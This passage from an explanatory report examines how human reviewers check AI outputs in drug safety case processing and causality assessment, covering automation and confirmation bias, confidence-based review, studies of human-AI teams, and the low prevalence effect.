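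Hakim and colleagues also argue for removing the worst errors before a person sees them. Even a reviewer who corrects an invented drug name may later remember it as true, and a guardrail could prevent this.

### Whether reviewers neglect what has no flag

A guardrail that draws reviewers' attention to some items may make them pay less attention to others. Hakim and colleagues did not test this, because their experts rated the translations rather than processing cases with and without the guardrails. The closest evidence is a prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, in which medical students missed dangerous medicines more often when the software failed to warn them than when they worked without an alert system.

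The students' results allow a rough estimate of how much a guardrail has to cover. Let *f* be the share of the model's errors that it flags. The students caught 92% of dangerous medicines with a correct alert, 22% when the software failed and 51% without any alerts. If case reviewers behaved the same way, the guardrail would help them find more errors overall only if

0.92 × *f* + 0.22 × (1 − *f*) > 0.51

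This requires *f* to be above about 41%. For a check that covers only drug names, *f* could easily be lower if the model also makes many mistakes with dates and adverse events. Reviewers would then find more of the wrong drugs but fewer errors in total. The company might still prefer this, because a wrong drug usually does more harm than a date three days off.

The estimate is probably pessimistic, because the faulty software in the students' experiment also gave them a false alert, and case reviewers may understand that a name check ignores dates. A company could mark fields that no guardrail covers as "not checked" so that reviewers don't take the absence of a flag as approval. Nobody appears to have tested this in case processing, and if most fields carried the label, reviewers might soon stop noticing it.

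### Reviewing only the low-confidence fields

If the software gives each field a confidence score, a company can automatically accept the fields that score above a threshold and have people review only the rest. Bryant (2026), in *Leap of fAIth*, expects this to replace the practice of reviewing every field. He argues that a year of reliable data on a field should be enough to justify the change, but acknowledges that regulators haven't said whether they would accept it. Bryant is a general manager at ArisGlobal, which sells drug safety software and could benefit from the change.

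Reviewing only the fields with the lowest confidence is still worth considering, because it gives reviewers fewer chances to change correct outputs. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 fields, the model gets 50 wrong, and reviewers catch 40% of the errors they see and wrongly change 2% of the correct outputs they see. If they review only the 150 fields with the lowest confidence, the number of errors left after review depends on how many of the 50 errors are in those fields.

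| What people review | Errors among the reviewed fields | Errors corrected | Errors left | Errors added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| All 1,000 fields | 50 | 20 | 30 | 19 | 49 |
| 150 fields, useful scores | 30 | 12 | 38 | 2.4 | 40.4 |
| 150 fields, misleading scores | 5 | 2 | 48 | 2.9 | 50.9 |

When the scores are useful, reviewing 15% of the fields leaves fewer errors than reviewing all of them. Reviewers correct fewer of the model's mistakes (12 instead of 20), but they add far fewer of their own. They might also catch a larger share of the mistakes in the fields they review because they have more time for each one. Full review still does less harm if a missed error is more than about twice as harmful as a wrongful override, as it often will be for seriousness.

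If the scores are misleading, the fields selected for review contain fewer errors than a random selection would, and the review does slightly more harm than good. Hakim and colleagues' finding suggests this could happen, though their model was small and they measured uncertainty over whole cases rather than individual fields. A company would have to test the scores on its own model, field by field.

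Even with useful scores, 20 of the 50 errors are in fields that nobody reviews. These confident errors may also have something in common. CIOMS describes an unpublished example from practice in which an AI triage system missed some serious cases. Drug safety experts used LIME, a method for estimating which words influenced a prediction, and found that the system relied on the drug's name. It had learned that over-the-counter medicines were unlikely to cause serious events.

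CIOMS does not give the system's confidence scores, but a model that has learned such a rule could well assign high confidence scores when applying it. A review of only low-confidence cases would then repeatedly miss the same kind of serious case. In this example, people found the problem by examining why the system had failed in particular cases, which they could do only because someone had noticed the failures.

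Fluent text from a language model can also hide weak evidence. *Confident but unsupported*, a study of how language models assess liver injury caused by drugs, warns that a model can cite valid records and still overstate what they show. A source reference next to a field therefore does not guarantee that the model has interpreted the source correctly, as when the onset date was linked to the wrong "14 August".

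In the Leeds record, the reviewer won't see the wrong date if the model gives it a high confidence score. She probably won't see that trimethoprim is missing either, because the software has no extracted drug to score and may treat the empty line as a high-confidence "none". The model might give "serious" a lower score, since the letter calls the admission a precaution. The reviewer would then see only "serious", which is correct, and confirmation bias would push her to change it.

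A year of data may not solve these problems. If "reliable" means that reviewers rarely changed a field, the data may show only that they had stopped checking. Bryant would probably accept this objection, as he writes that human oversight counts as evidence only if someone also measures the reviewer's judgement.

Bryant also points out that a model that seems unchanged may have new instructions or be a new version. A year of results could therefore come from several systems, none of which is the one in use today. The data may also lack the cases that matter most. If the triage system in CIOMS's example had processed only prescription drug cases in its first year, its results could have looked excellent until the company launched an over-the-counter product.

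A more cautious version of Bryant's proposal would set a separate threshold for each field and keep full review where high-confidence errors do the most harm. For example, the patient's sex might need little checking after a year with few errors. For the list of suspect medicines, reviewers should probably keep starting their check from the source document, whatever the confidence scores are.

### Tests of people and AI together

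Testing the model alone cannot show whether any of these arrangements works, because the final record depends on what reviewers do with the output. CIOMS acknowledges that people working in drug safety have little experience of testing humans and AI as a team. The few available studies mostly come from related fields, and they measure accuracy and time better than they measure bias.

Lu, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework*, studied skin reactions to cancer immunotherapy. They randomly selected 160 patients and gave their hospital notes to four non-dermatologists trained for the task. One pair read the notes without help, while the other also saw a yes-or-no recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4o and the excerpts that supported it. A single dermatologist who specialised in skin problems of cancer patients had decided the correct answers.

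| | Reviewers alone | AI alone | Reviewers with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with a reaction correctly identified | 79% | 82% | 91% |
| Share of patients without a reaction correctly identified | 87% | 88% | 92% |
| F1 score | 0.77 | – | 0.88 |
| Agreement between the two reviewers | 76.5% | – | 92.6% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.50 | – | 0.82 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement. Lu and colleagues measured the AI alone on the notes of 100 patients, so the middle column is not exactly comparable with the other two.

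The reviewers with AI did better on every measure, but each group had only two people. If the pair with AI was more skilled or more careful, they would have done better even without it. Lu and colleagues could have reduced this problem by having each reviewer work with the AI on half of the patients and without it on the other half.

The rise in agreement is ambiguous because both reviewers in the second pair saw the same recommendation for each patient. They would have agreed perfectly if they had copied it every time. A company that measures quality by agreement between reviewers could mistake shared automation bias for an improvement.

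The accuracy figures suggest that the reviewers did more than copy the AI's output. If the AI performed as well on the 160 patients as it did on the 100, it would have missed 18% of the patients with reactions. The reviewers who used it missed 9%, so they must have found at least half of the reactions that the AI missed. By the same reasoning, they corrected at least a third of its false alarms. These catch rates are higher than those of the students whose software failed to warn them, perhaps because the reviewers could read the notes and had no other task.

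However, this estimate comes from two different sets of patients. Lu and colleagues did not report how often reviewers accepted a wrong recommendation or rejected a correct one. A catch rate of one half would also mean that reviewers failed to catch many of the reactions the AI missed.

The time saving is also uncertain, because the reviewers reported it in a survey afterwards. Lu and colleagues put it at about 50%, but they also give average times of 15 minutes without the AI and 10 minutes with it, which is a saving of one third.

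Another comparison comes from searches of medical journals for reports of safety problems. *Post-market surveillance for literature on QuantiFERON TB Gold Plus* concerns a blood test for tuberculosis, which is a diagnostic test rather than a medicine. For 2024, the manual search found 111 articles, of which 95.5% were relevant, and an AI platform found 673, of which 98.2% were relevant. The platform missed three of the relevant articles that the manual search found, and none of the three described a new risk.

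Screening an article for relevance took about 16 seconds with the platform and 60 seconds by hand, but the platform found six times as many articles. If these times apply to every article, screening took about three hours with the platform and just under two hours by hand. An expert then needed about as long as before to appraise each full text. The main benefit was therefore a more complete search, and the total workload may well have grown.

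After reading the full texts, an expert rejected five of the articles that only the platform had found. Calculating the expert's catch rate would also require the number of unsuitable articles that the expert accepted, which cannot be determined from precision and speed.

*Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* cites a study in which pharmacists also worked with a language model. Across 16 medical specialties, their detection of serious harm from medication improved 1.5-fold compared with working alone. This task is closer to drug safety than skin reactions in hospital notes, and the result is good reason to expect that such teams can work. But detection may have improved on average and still worsened in the cases where the model was wrong.

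Some people in the industry now argue that companies should test the reviewer as well. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for AstraZeneca, Nvidia or the clinical research company IQVIA, present a framework for validating AI agents in clinical development in *VITAL*. They treat human review as a control that a company must validate as part of the workflow, and they assess a system's risk before counting the reviewer as protection. Although their framework doesn't cover case processing, the same rule would suit use case A, where CIOMS counts the reviewer as a safeguard without reporting what share of errors the reviewer catches.

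To test how well reviewers check extracted case data, a company would need a correct answer for every field, from experts who had not seen the model's output. It could then measure how often reviewers catch errors and how often they wrongly override correct outputs, with separate results for wrong values, missing items and correct outputs that reviewers find surprising. A pre-filled form that saves 20 minutes may also change how people read, so the company would also have to compare reviewers who see the pre-filled form with reviewers who start from an empty one.

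With too few records, a company could measure its reviewers' overall catch rate precisely and still know little about how often they notice a missing suspect drug. If a model makes an average of 2.4 errors per record, 200 records contain about 480 errors, enough to estimate an overall catch rate of around 50% to within about 5 percentage points. But if only 20 of those errors are missing suspect drugs, the margin for these is about 22 points either way, even before allowing for differences between reviewers.

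## Checking AI assessments of causality and expectedness

Experts often cannot settle whether a medicine caused a patient's rash, though they can settle whether a letter names a second medicine. A company may therefore have no correct answer to compare its reviewers' causality assessments with. Expectedness is easier to check because it depends on a written list of known reactions.

### Six categories and ten questions

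Two methods of judging causality are in wide use. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC), which manages the WHO's global database of adverse reaction reports, define six categories:

| WHO-UMC category | Typical case |
|---|---|
| Certain | The timing fits, nothing else explains the event, and it stops when the patient stops the drug and returns on restarting |
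| Probable/likely | The timing fits, other causes are unlikely, and the patient improves after stopping |
| Possible | The timing fits, but another drug or a disease could also explain the event |
| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, and something else plausibly explains the event |
| Conditional/unclassified | The assessor needs more data and may still get them |
| Unassessable/unclassifiable | The report is too incomplete or contradictory, and nobody can fill the gaps |

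An assessor can judge causality by weighing all the evidence together and picking a category, or by using the Naranjo scale. The scale has ten questions, and each answer scores from −1 to +2 points. A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful".

In the Cork case, suppose no earlier report has conclusively linked the blood pressure tablet to low sodium. The woman's sodium fell after she started the tablet (+2), she recovered after stopping it (+1), and a blood test confirmed the problem (+1). Six other questions, such as whether the event returned when she restarted the tablet or took a placebo, score 0 for lack of information or earlier reports. The remaining question is whether something else could have caused the event on its own. A reviewer who blames sertraline subtracts 1, for a total of 3, "possible". A reviewer who rules sertraline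 out, perhaps because the woman had taken it for years with normal sodium, adds 2, for a total of 6, "probable".

Both reviewers have read the same email but disagree about whether the tablet caused the event, and nobody can check what would have happened in May without the tablet. Restarting it would help, but doctors seldom do that after a serious reaction. *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that only 0.4% of the FDA's 1.48 million cases for 2024 contained evidence that the event had returned when the drug was restarted.

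It is hard to call a reviewer's causality assessment biased when there is no correct answer to compare it with, but researchers can still test what influences it. They could show some reviewers an AI assessment of "probable" and others "possible" for the same report, then compare the final assessments to measure how strongly the AI output affects them. They could also hide the product's name from half of the reviewers. If those who know the name attribute the event to the drug less often, knowing the product is affecting their judgement, although this could reflect sound pharmacological knowledge.

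### How often experts agree

Ha and colleagues had three pharmacovigilance experts independently assess 337 pairs of a drug and an adverse event from 55 FDA cases. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.762. Like Cohen's kappa, this corrects for chance, but it works for more than two people:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

By consensus, the experts rated 61% of the pairs "unlikely", 26% "probable" and 12% "possible". With those shares, two experts would agree by chance about 45% of the time, so a kappa of 0.762 means they agreed on about 87% of pairs.

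This agreement is probably better than in ordinary practice. In a first pilot, the experts failed to reach a kappa of 0.50 without complete three-way disagreements. They then discussed how to interpret the criteria and reached 0.641 in a second pilot before starting on the main cases. The sample also included many cases with long lists of drugs, several of which may have been easy to dismiss.

An earlier FDA study found less agreement. *Trust but Verify* (Ball, Talal and colleagues, 2024) reports that the study's three adjudicators all agreed on only 61% of reports, even after the researchers reduced the scale to two groups (at least "possible", and "unlikely" or "unassessable"). Wu and colleagues give the same figure. When three people answer a yes-or-no question and don't all agree, exactly one of the three pairs agrees. On average, two adjudicators therefore agreed on about 74% of reports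 (61% plus a third of 39%). If a company's reviewers agreed with its AI tool that often, they would reject about a quarter of its outputs even without any bias.

In *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment*, by contrast, Heckmann, Papoutsi and colleagues (2026) report that their two assessors agreed on every question and every final verdict across all 150 reports. Heckmann and colleagues count this as a strength because it gives the models an unambiguous standard. But it means the assessors' answers matched 1,500 times on the Naranjo scale alone, which is hard to reconcile with the other two studies if the assessors worked independently.

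### How well AI reproduces the experts' verdicts

Ha and colleagues tested four general-purpose language models on the same 337 pairs, using six styles of instruction and five runs of each. The table shows each model's results with its best style, along with the score a tool would get by always answering "unlikely".

| Model | Share matching the experts | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.4% | 0.640 |
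| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4% | 0.514 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.6% | 0.495 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.1% | 0.435 |
| Always "unlikely" | 60.8% | 0 |

The weakest combination of model and instructions matched the experts on only 58.3% of pairs, fewer than a tool that always answered "unlikely" would have. The models received structured data from database fields, so they might do worse on raw narratives.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's typical error was to misclassify pairs that experts considered "possible". It classified only 28% of these correctly, compared with 91% of the pairs experts considered "unlikely", and labelled most of the other "possible" pairs "unlikely" or "probable". These errors matter because Ha and colleagues suggest that the model sort cases and experts look carefully at those it labels "possible". The model gave that label about 174 times over the five runs. If experts reviewed only those verdicts,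 they would see 54 of the 195 verdicts on pairs that belonged in that category, and they would not see about 64% of all the model's errors.

Repeated runs of the same model agreed with each other (kappa 0.730 to 0.915) about as well as the experts did, or better. Ha and colleagues take this to mean that the models vary about as much as experts do. But five runs of one model resemble one person answering five times rather than five different people. A reviewer who sees the same verdict each time may feel reassured even when the model is repeating a mistake.

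Heckmann and colleagues tested three much smaller models trained on biomedical text. The best result matched the assessors' Naranjo category in 63.3% of reports. The same model with the same style of instruction matched in only 23.3% when it used a method they call WHO-UMC. They describe this method as a four-step procedure for events after vaccination, not as the six categories above. Models of this size seem to do better with a list of small questions than with one broad judgement.

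The models were weakest at judging whether the reaction was already known, whether the timing fitted, whether something else could explain the event, and whether objective evidence confirmed it. They also repeated parts of their instructions as if these were answers, and gave scores without justification. Where the assessors wrote "unknown", the models tended to give a definite answer. These definite answers could easily encourage automation bias, because they hide uncertainty that should make a reviewer hesitate.

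*Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models for Causality Assessment of Individual Case Safety Reports* (Abate and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose models on reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. Ha and colleagues cite 71% agreement with experts for ChatGPT and 53% for Gemini. *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026) points out that these figures are medians for individual questions, so they are not comparable with agreement on final verdicts. Both models also failed to recognise some reactions listed in the product information, and Gemini's answers varied markedly when the researchers repeated the assessment.

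In all three studies, people only supplied the reference answers. Nobody checked the AI's output as a reviewer would, so the results say nothing directly about automation bias or confirmation bias. Two other projects come closer:

| Project | What people did with the output | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Lopez and colleagues | A junior assessor read the AI's reasoning and chose the Naranjo scores | How she would have scored wrong reasoning |
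| Algarvio and colleagues | A regional centre in Porto uses the output as a preliminary assessment | Whether it changes the experts' verdicts |

Lopez and colleagues built a system of four AI agents that search the literature, check the drug label, classify the event as an objective sign or a subjective symptom, and reason about the case. When a junior assessor scored 1,562 drug-event combinations based on the system's reasoning, the final category matched the reference standard for 79.4% of them (kappa 0.587). However, a junior assessor also drafted the reference scores, which a senior expert then reviewed. This appears to have been the same person, in which case part of the agreement is between two sets of her own scores. In addition, a single report supplied 371 of the combinations.

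The agreement figures for individual questions also need careful interpretation. Agreement was 100% on five of the ten questions because information was missing and every score was zero. On alternative causes, agreement was 85.4%, but kappa was only 0.269. The AI-assisted score was lower than the reference in 205 combinations and higher in 23, so assessors working from the AI's reasoning might attribute events to other drugs or diseases too readily.

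### A network that predicts the expert

The Porto centre has used its tool since 2018, so the tool has a longer record of use than any of the language models. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance*, a review by Algarvio, Conceição and colleagues (2025), describes it as a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked factors with a probability for each link. Staff enter details such as the suspected drug and what happened when the patient stopped taking it, and the network calculates how likely each causality category is. The centre uses the tool mainly to meet deadlines when its experts are busy or absent.

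In one real case, a 50-year-old man developed hives on the day he took ciprofloxacin, an antibiotic, and recovered after stopping it. He was also taking paracetamol. The network assigned an 83.15% probability to the expert grading the case "probable". A hurried reviewer could misread this prediction about the expert's grade as an 83% chance that ciprofloxacin caused the hives.

Algarvio and colleagues acknowledge that the network may have inherited the biases of the expert whose assessments shaped it. Anyone at the centre who checks a case against the output may therefore be comparing her view with the way a colleague used to assess cases. Nobody has updated the network since 2018, although the COVID-19 vaccination campaign brought in many more reports from the public.

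Algarvio and colleagues report that the expert agreed with 87.3% of the network's "probable" grades and 71.4% of its "definitive" grades, the highest level. They also write that every error was conservative, one level below the expert's grade. These claims cannot both be true, because a wrong "definitive" grade must be too high. A centre that believed the errors were always too low might learn to raise doubtful grades and accept high ones, which would be a mistake if some of the high grades were wrong.

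CIOMS devotes one of its eight AI use cases, use case E, to causality assessment. Evidence on the people who check such tools remains scattered. *AI for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (Ohta, Ota and Ohta, 2026) describes a planned review of the field and lists automation bias among the risks. Its preliminary search found no existing systematic or scoping review on the subject.

### Why FDA reviewers accepted one tool and not another

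FDA safety reviewers have had the opposite problem from automation bias. Ball and colleagues report that the reviewers welcomed software that finds duplicate reports but remained sceptical of software that judges causality, even though the reviewers had helped to develop and test the tools.

The duplicate finder compared mostly the same details that reviewers compared by hand, and showed them which ones matched. They could quickly confirm a suggested pair, and a mistake had fewer consequences. Reviewers could not check the causality tool's verdict in this way, because it was based on some features that people don't use and left out their outside knowledge, such as what they knew about the patient's other medicines. They would still have had to assess every report themselves, so the tool saved little work. Some also worried that they would miss an important report if the tool labelled it "not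 assessable".

This looks more like reasonable caution than confirmation bias. The reviewers had information that the tool lacked, and the tool did not perform well enough to be used without them. But human adjudicators disagree so often that it would have been hard to show whether the reviewers or the tool was right.

Ball and colleagues, like Wu and colleagues, note that there is no complete account of how human experts reach a verdict. Without one, developers don't know what to reproduce and reviewers don't know what to verify. Ball and colleagues want the profession to write down its rules of inference and the data they apply to: the exposure, the timing, other drugs, the natural course of the patient's illnesses, medical history, and what happened after stopping or restarting the drug. They suggest recording reviewers' steps in real time and measuring how uncertain the algorithm is.

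A stated framework would help with both automation bias and confirmation bias, because reviewers could see which step of the AI's reasoning they reject. The verdicts could still be wrong. If experts have always given too much weight to the label, a faithful record of their reasoning will include that mistake, just as the Porto network may include its expert's mistakes.

Ball and colleagues propose "tunable" algorithms, whose features and performance reviewers can adjust, partly because reviewers lose trust in a rigid tool when its results differ from what they expect. Such tuning could strengthen confirmation bias. Reviewers should be able to adjust a tool to include relevant facts it had ignored, but if they adjust it until it stops giving surprising answers, they would remove the outputs from which they could learn most. A company could reduce this risk by requiring reviewers to choose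 the settings before they see the tool's assessment, and by logging every later change.

### A pancreatitis that the software called expected

In a hypothetical trial of an arthritis drug, a hospital in Gdańsk reports on Monday 7 September 2026 that a 44-year-old woman has been admitted with acute pancreatitis. Her doctor suspects the drug caused it, and her life is not in danger. To decide whether a reaction in a trial is expected, the company checks the reference safety information, usually found in the investigator's brochure, a summary of what is known about the drug for the trial's doctors. The reference safety information for this drug lists "lipase increased", a raised level of a pancreatic enzyme, but not pancreatitis.

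The software finds no exact match, but it classes the two terms as medically related and marks the reaction "expected". The reviewer has already handled a dozen reports of raised lipase from this trial, so the label looks right to her and she accepts it. In fact, the reaction is serious, suspected and unexpected, so the company should send an expedited report by 22 September. It sends none, and the doctors in the trial go on treating patients with stomach pain without the warning they should have had.

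Automation bias and confirmation bias both favour acceptance here, so general advice to be sceptical would hardly help.

The label-checking agent that Lopez and colleagues built works similarly to this invented software. It looks for an exact match and, if there is none, uses a language model to check whether the event is medically related to one on the label. Accepting a related event can be useful for the Naranjo question about earlier evidence, which they designed the agent for, but it is too loose a test for regulatory expectedness. Even for the Naranjo question, agreement with the reference standard was 89.3%, below their target of more than 95%.

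An expedited report from a trial requires judgements that the event is serious, that the drug may have caused it, and that it is unexpected. A wrong "no" on any of these stops the report. If each judgement is a wrong "no" in 5% of the cases that qualify, and the errors are independent, the company misses 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of the reports it should expedite. If reviewers catch half of each type of error, it still misses about 7%.

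A simple safeguard for expectedness is to require the reviewer to select the line of the reference document that lists the reaction before she accepts "expected". If the listed term is "lipase increased" and the reported term is "acute pancreatitis", seeing them together gives her a good chance of noticing that one is a laboratory finding and the other a disease. She doesn't need to select a line for "unexpected", which is the safer answer when she is unsure. The rule will lead some reviewers to reject a correct "expected" over a trivial difference in wording and send needless reports, but coding both terms in MedDRA first should prevent many of these.

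### An eye drop that could not affect the heart

In another invented case, a pharmacist in Lyon reports that a 67-year-old man fainted three days after starting a company's new eye drops. A heart tracing in hospital showed a very slow heartbeat. His heartbeat returned to normal when he stopped the drops and slowed again when he restarted them at home.

Suppose an AI rates the causal link between a drug and a patient's heart episode as "probable". The company's safety team believes that too little of the drug enters the blood to affect the heart, so the reviewer attributes the episode to undiagnosed heart disease and changes the rating to "unlikely". Two years later, a study finds that some patients absorb enough of the drug to slow the heart, which means the reviewer overrode a correct rating.

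The regulator still receives the report because it is spontaneous, but the damage comes later, when reports are grouped into case series. Ball and colleagues explain that FDA reviewers build these series from reports they have judged to be causally associated with the drug. If this company works in the same way, its series on heart problems will leave out the man, and probably the next patient too. The team can then cite the lack of convincing cases as evidence that the drops don't affect the heart.

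The reviewer should not simply have ignored what she knew about the drug. Suppose that, before reading the report, she has good reason to put the chance of such an effect in this patient at 1%. Also suppose that the details of the case, especially the return of the slow heartbeat, are 50 times as likely if the drops caused it as if they didn't. Her odds should then rise from 1:99 to 50:99, a probability of about 34%. She can therefore doubt the link without being biased, but 34% is far too high for her to dismiss it.

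She shows confirmation bias if she also lets her belief weaken the evidence. She might decide that the man probably remembered the dates wrongly, or that the second episode was a coincidence, mainly because she believes the drops cannot affect the heart. If she treats the details as only five times as likely with a causal link as without one, she arrives at a probability of about 5%. She has then counted her belief twice, once as a starting point and once as a reason to discount the evidence.

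### Where the expectations come from

A reviewer's expectations often start with the product label. A listed reaction has usually happened before, so it is reasonable to consider a new case more plausible. The Naranjo scale reflects this by adding a point for earlier conclusive reports. But the absence of a reaction from a new drug's label is weak evidence that the drug cannot cause it, and new reactions are the most important ones for pharmacovigilance to find. Ball and colleagues give the example of natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug that experts linked to a rare brain infection after only a few cases, because the infection was so unusual, the drug plausibly suppressed the immune system and the infectious agent was present.

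Earlier cases also influence both human and AI assessments. In part of their study, Lopez and colleagues gave the model up to three similar cases that the experts had already scored. In 60 combinations where the model's original scores had differed from the experts' on at least one of three questions, agreement on alternative causes rose from 65.0% to 83.3%. The size of the improvement is uncertain because they had selected combinations with disagreements and could not verify that the saved scores came from the original runs. Even a real improvement would show only that the model's scores had moved closer to the experts'. If the experts overlooked a type of reaction in earlier cases, the model could learn to overlook it too.

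Employers may influence expectations too. A company's reviewer may hope that its drug is safe, and may know that a "probable" verdict will lead to awkward meetings. A regulator's reviewer may fear missing a danger more than raising a false alarm. None of the studies above measured either effect. One of the two assessors in Heckmann and colleagues' study was a doctor at Novo Nordisk, which makes semaglutide, one of the drugs in the sample. Nothing suggests that this affected the scores. Still, researchers who judge AI against company staff should compare the staff's verdicts on the company's own products with those of outsiders.

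### Judging one criterion at a time

The Lyon reviewer would have found her verdict harder to defend if she had scored each criterion first. The case gets 2 points for timing, 1 for recovery after stopping the drug, 2 for the return of the problem and 1 for the heart tracing. Even if she subtracts a point because heart disease could have caused the episode, the total is 5, which is still "probable". Preferring another explanation would not be enough to reach "doubtful", because she would also have to deny facts in the report.

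This separates her reading of the evidence from her belief about the drug, so that she doesn't count the belief twice. The drawback is that the Naranjo scale has no question about whether the drug could plausibly produce the effect, so it leaves out her best argument. The WHO-UMC approach allows that argument but lets expectations influence the result more. A company could use the ten Naranjo questions and then ask for a separate written judgement of plausibility, so that a later reader can see how much the verdict depends on it.

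Reviewers can also work backwards from the category they want. In the Cork case, a reviewer who wants "possible" can take 3 points off the total by answering just one question differently. Hiding the total until she has answered every question would make this harder, though an experienced reviewer can add up ten small numbers in her head. Hiding the AI's scores as well would keep her answers independent, but the experiments on the order of review suggest that she might then defend those answers too stubbornly.

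Citing a passage for each criterion works well for some questions and badly for others:

| Criterion | What the reviewer can cite | What she still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The dates of the first dose and of the event | Whether the interval is plausible |
| Stopping or restarting | The sentence describing what happened | Whether the event would have changed anyway |
| Objective evidence | The test result | Very little |
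| Other causes | The other drugs and illnesses in the report | Whether one of them could be responsible |
| Earlier evidence | The label or a published case | Whether it describes the same reaction |

Citations should therefore help most when the AI has invented or misread a fact. They would not have changed the Lyon reviewer's mind, because she accepted the facts but rejected the conclusion. A citation also can't point to missing information, so the form needs a "not stated" option. The models in Heckmann and colleagues' study tended not to give that answer. When a model does give it, the reviewer should have to search the report before accepting it.

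The final category alone is a poor guide to whether the AI's reasoning was sound. Heckmann and colleagues' best combination matched the assessors' category in 95 of 150 reports but their exact score in only 36. In the other 59 matching reports, different answers led to the same category. A reviewer who checked only the category would have accepted all 59, even if the AI had used a wrong date or overlooked a drug. The category differed in 55 reports, although Heckmann and colleagues describe the differences in score as small and almost never enough to change the category.

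These results concern models, and none of the studies compared reviewers who scored criteria separately with reviewers who gave an overall verdict. Researchers could test this in a fairly simple trial by randomly assigning reviewers to one method or the other and giving them all the same reports, with both right and wrong AI reasoning. They could then measure how often reviewers accept a wrong date or dismiss a documented recovery, since those facts have correct answers even when the cause of the event does not.

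Experts will sometimes disagree whichever method they use, so a company has to decide how to handle disagreements. Ha and colleagues used the majority verdict and asked a fourth expert when there was none. That gives researchers one answer per case, but it makes a 2–1 split look as certain as a unanimous verdict. An AI tool that gave the minority answer would count as wrong, even though one of the three experts gave the same answer. This may explain some of the models' poor results on "possible".

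Recording each verdict and the criterion behind it would make it possible to tell such cases from plain mistakes. Two or three full assessments of every report would be too much work in daily practice, but a database can keep the AI's original verdict alongside the reviewer's with almost no extra effort. The Lyon report would then show both "probable" and "unlikely", with the reason "too little absorption". Someone who later searched for heart problems that the AI had linked to the drops would find this report and any others the team had rejected for the same reason.

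Regulators still need one decision about whether to report a case, so the company also needs a rule for when assessors disagree. The cautious rule is to treat an event as suspected if any qualified assessor considers a causal link reasonably possible. Since experts often disagree even on a yes-or-no answer, this rule could add many reports of doubtful value. The company could limit the extra work by asking for a second human assessment only when the reviewer has downgraded the AI's verdict on a serious, unlisted event. This would include the Lyon case but not the Gdańsk case, where the reviewer and the software agreed.

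## Planted errors, sampling checks and reviewer training

An ordinary workflow would never reveal the mistake in the Gdańsk case, because the reviewer and the software agreed. To find such mistakes, a company can have someone recheck a sample of finished cases. It can also plant wrong outputs and count how many the reviewers correct. As software improves, real mistakes become rarer, and people tend to miss a larger share of rare things. Most of the evidence for this tendency comes from students looking for letters on a screen, and some from radiologists and airport security staff. The one example from drug safety is an anecdote.

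### Why people miss rare targets

In a visual search experiment, people look at a series of images and say whether each contains a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. Wolfe and colleagues varied how often the target appeared. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This tendency to miss more targets when they are rare is called the low prevalence effect. Rich and colleagues, whom CIOMS cites on the subject, found it even when people only had to spot a horizontal line among vertical ones.

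Experts are also susceptible to the low-prevalence effect. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite studies that found it in trained radiologists and American airport screeners. Some real targets are rarer than those in most experiments. For example, breast cancer screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

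People could miss rare targets because they become worse at telling targets from other things, or because they demand stronger evidence before they say "target". Signal detection theory separates the two:

sensitivity = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

threshold = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations. For a case reviewer, the hit rate is the catch rate *a*, and the false alarm rate is the wrongful override rate *b*. A reviewer who catches 80% of wrong outputs and overrides 5% of correct ones has a sensitivity of about 2.5. If she raises her threshold until she overrides only 1% of correct outputs, and her sensitivity (her ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones) stays the same, her catch rate falls to 56% and she misses more than twice as many errors.

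Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, people mainly raised their threshold for reporting one, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1). The change in sensitivity was not statistically significant, nor was the difference between professionals and novices. The average shift may be too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked the data to be included.

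A higher threshold is partly sensible. A reviewer who wants to do as little harm as possible should change an output only if what she sees is more than

(1 − *e*) × *W* / (*e* × *M*)

times as likely with a wrong output as with a correct one. As before, *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *M* the harm from a wrong output that stands and *W* the harm from a wrongful override. If both mistakes are equally harmful, this ratio is 19 when 5% of outputs are wrong and 99 when 1% are. She is therefore right to demand more evidence before overruling a better tool. But if a missed error is ten times as harmful, the ratios are only 1.9 and 9.9. The low prevalence effect does most damage when people raise their threshold without regard to how harmful a miss would be.

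People may also stop looking too soon. Wolfe and colleagues' account includes a second, "quitting" threshold, which determines how long someone searches before answering "no target". In case review, the first threshold would affect how wrong an onset date has to look before the reviewer changes it, and the quitting threshold would affect how much of the letter she reads before deciding nothing is missing from the form.

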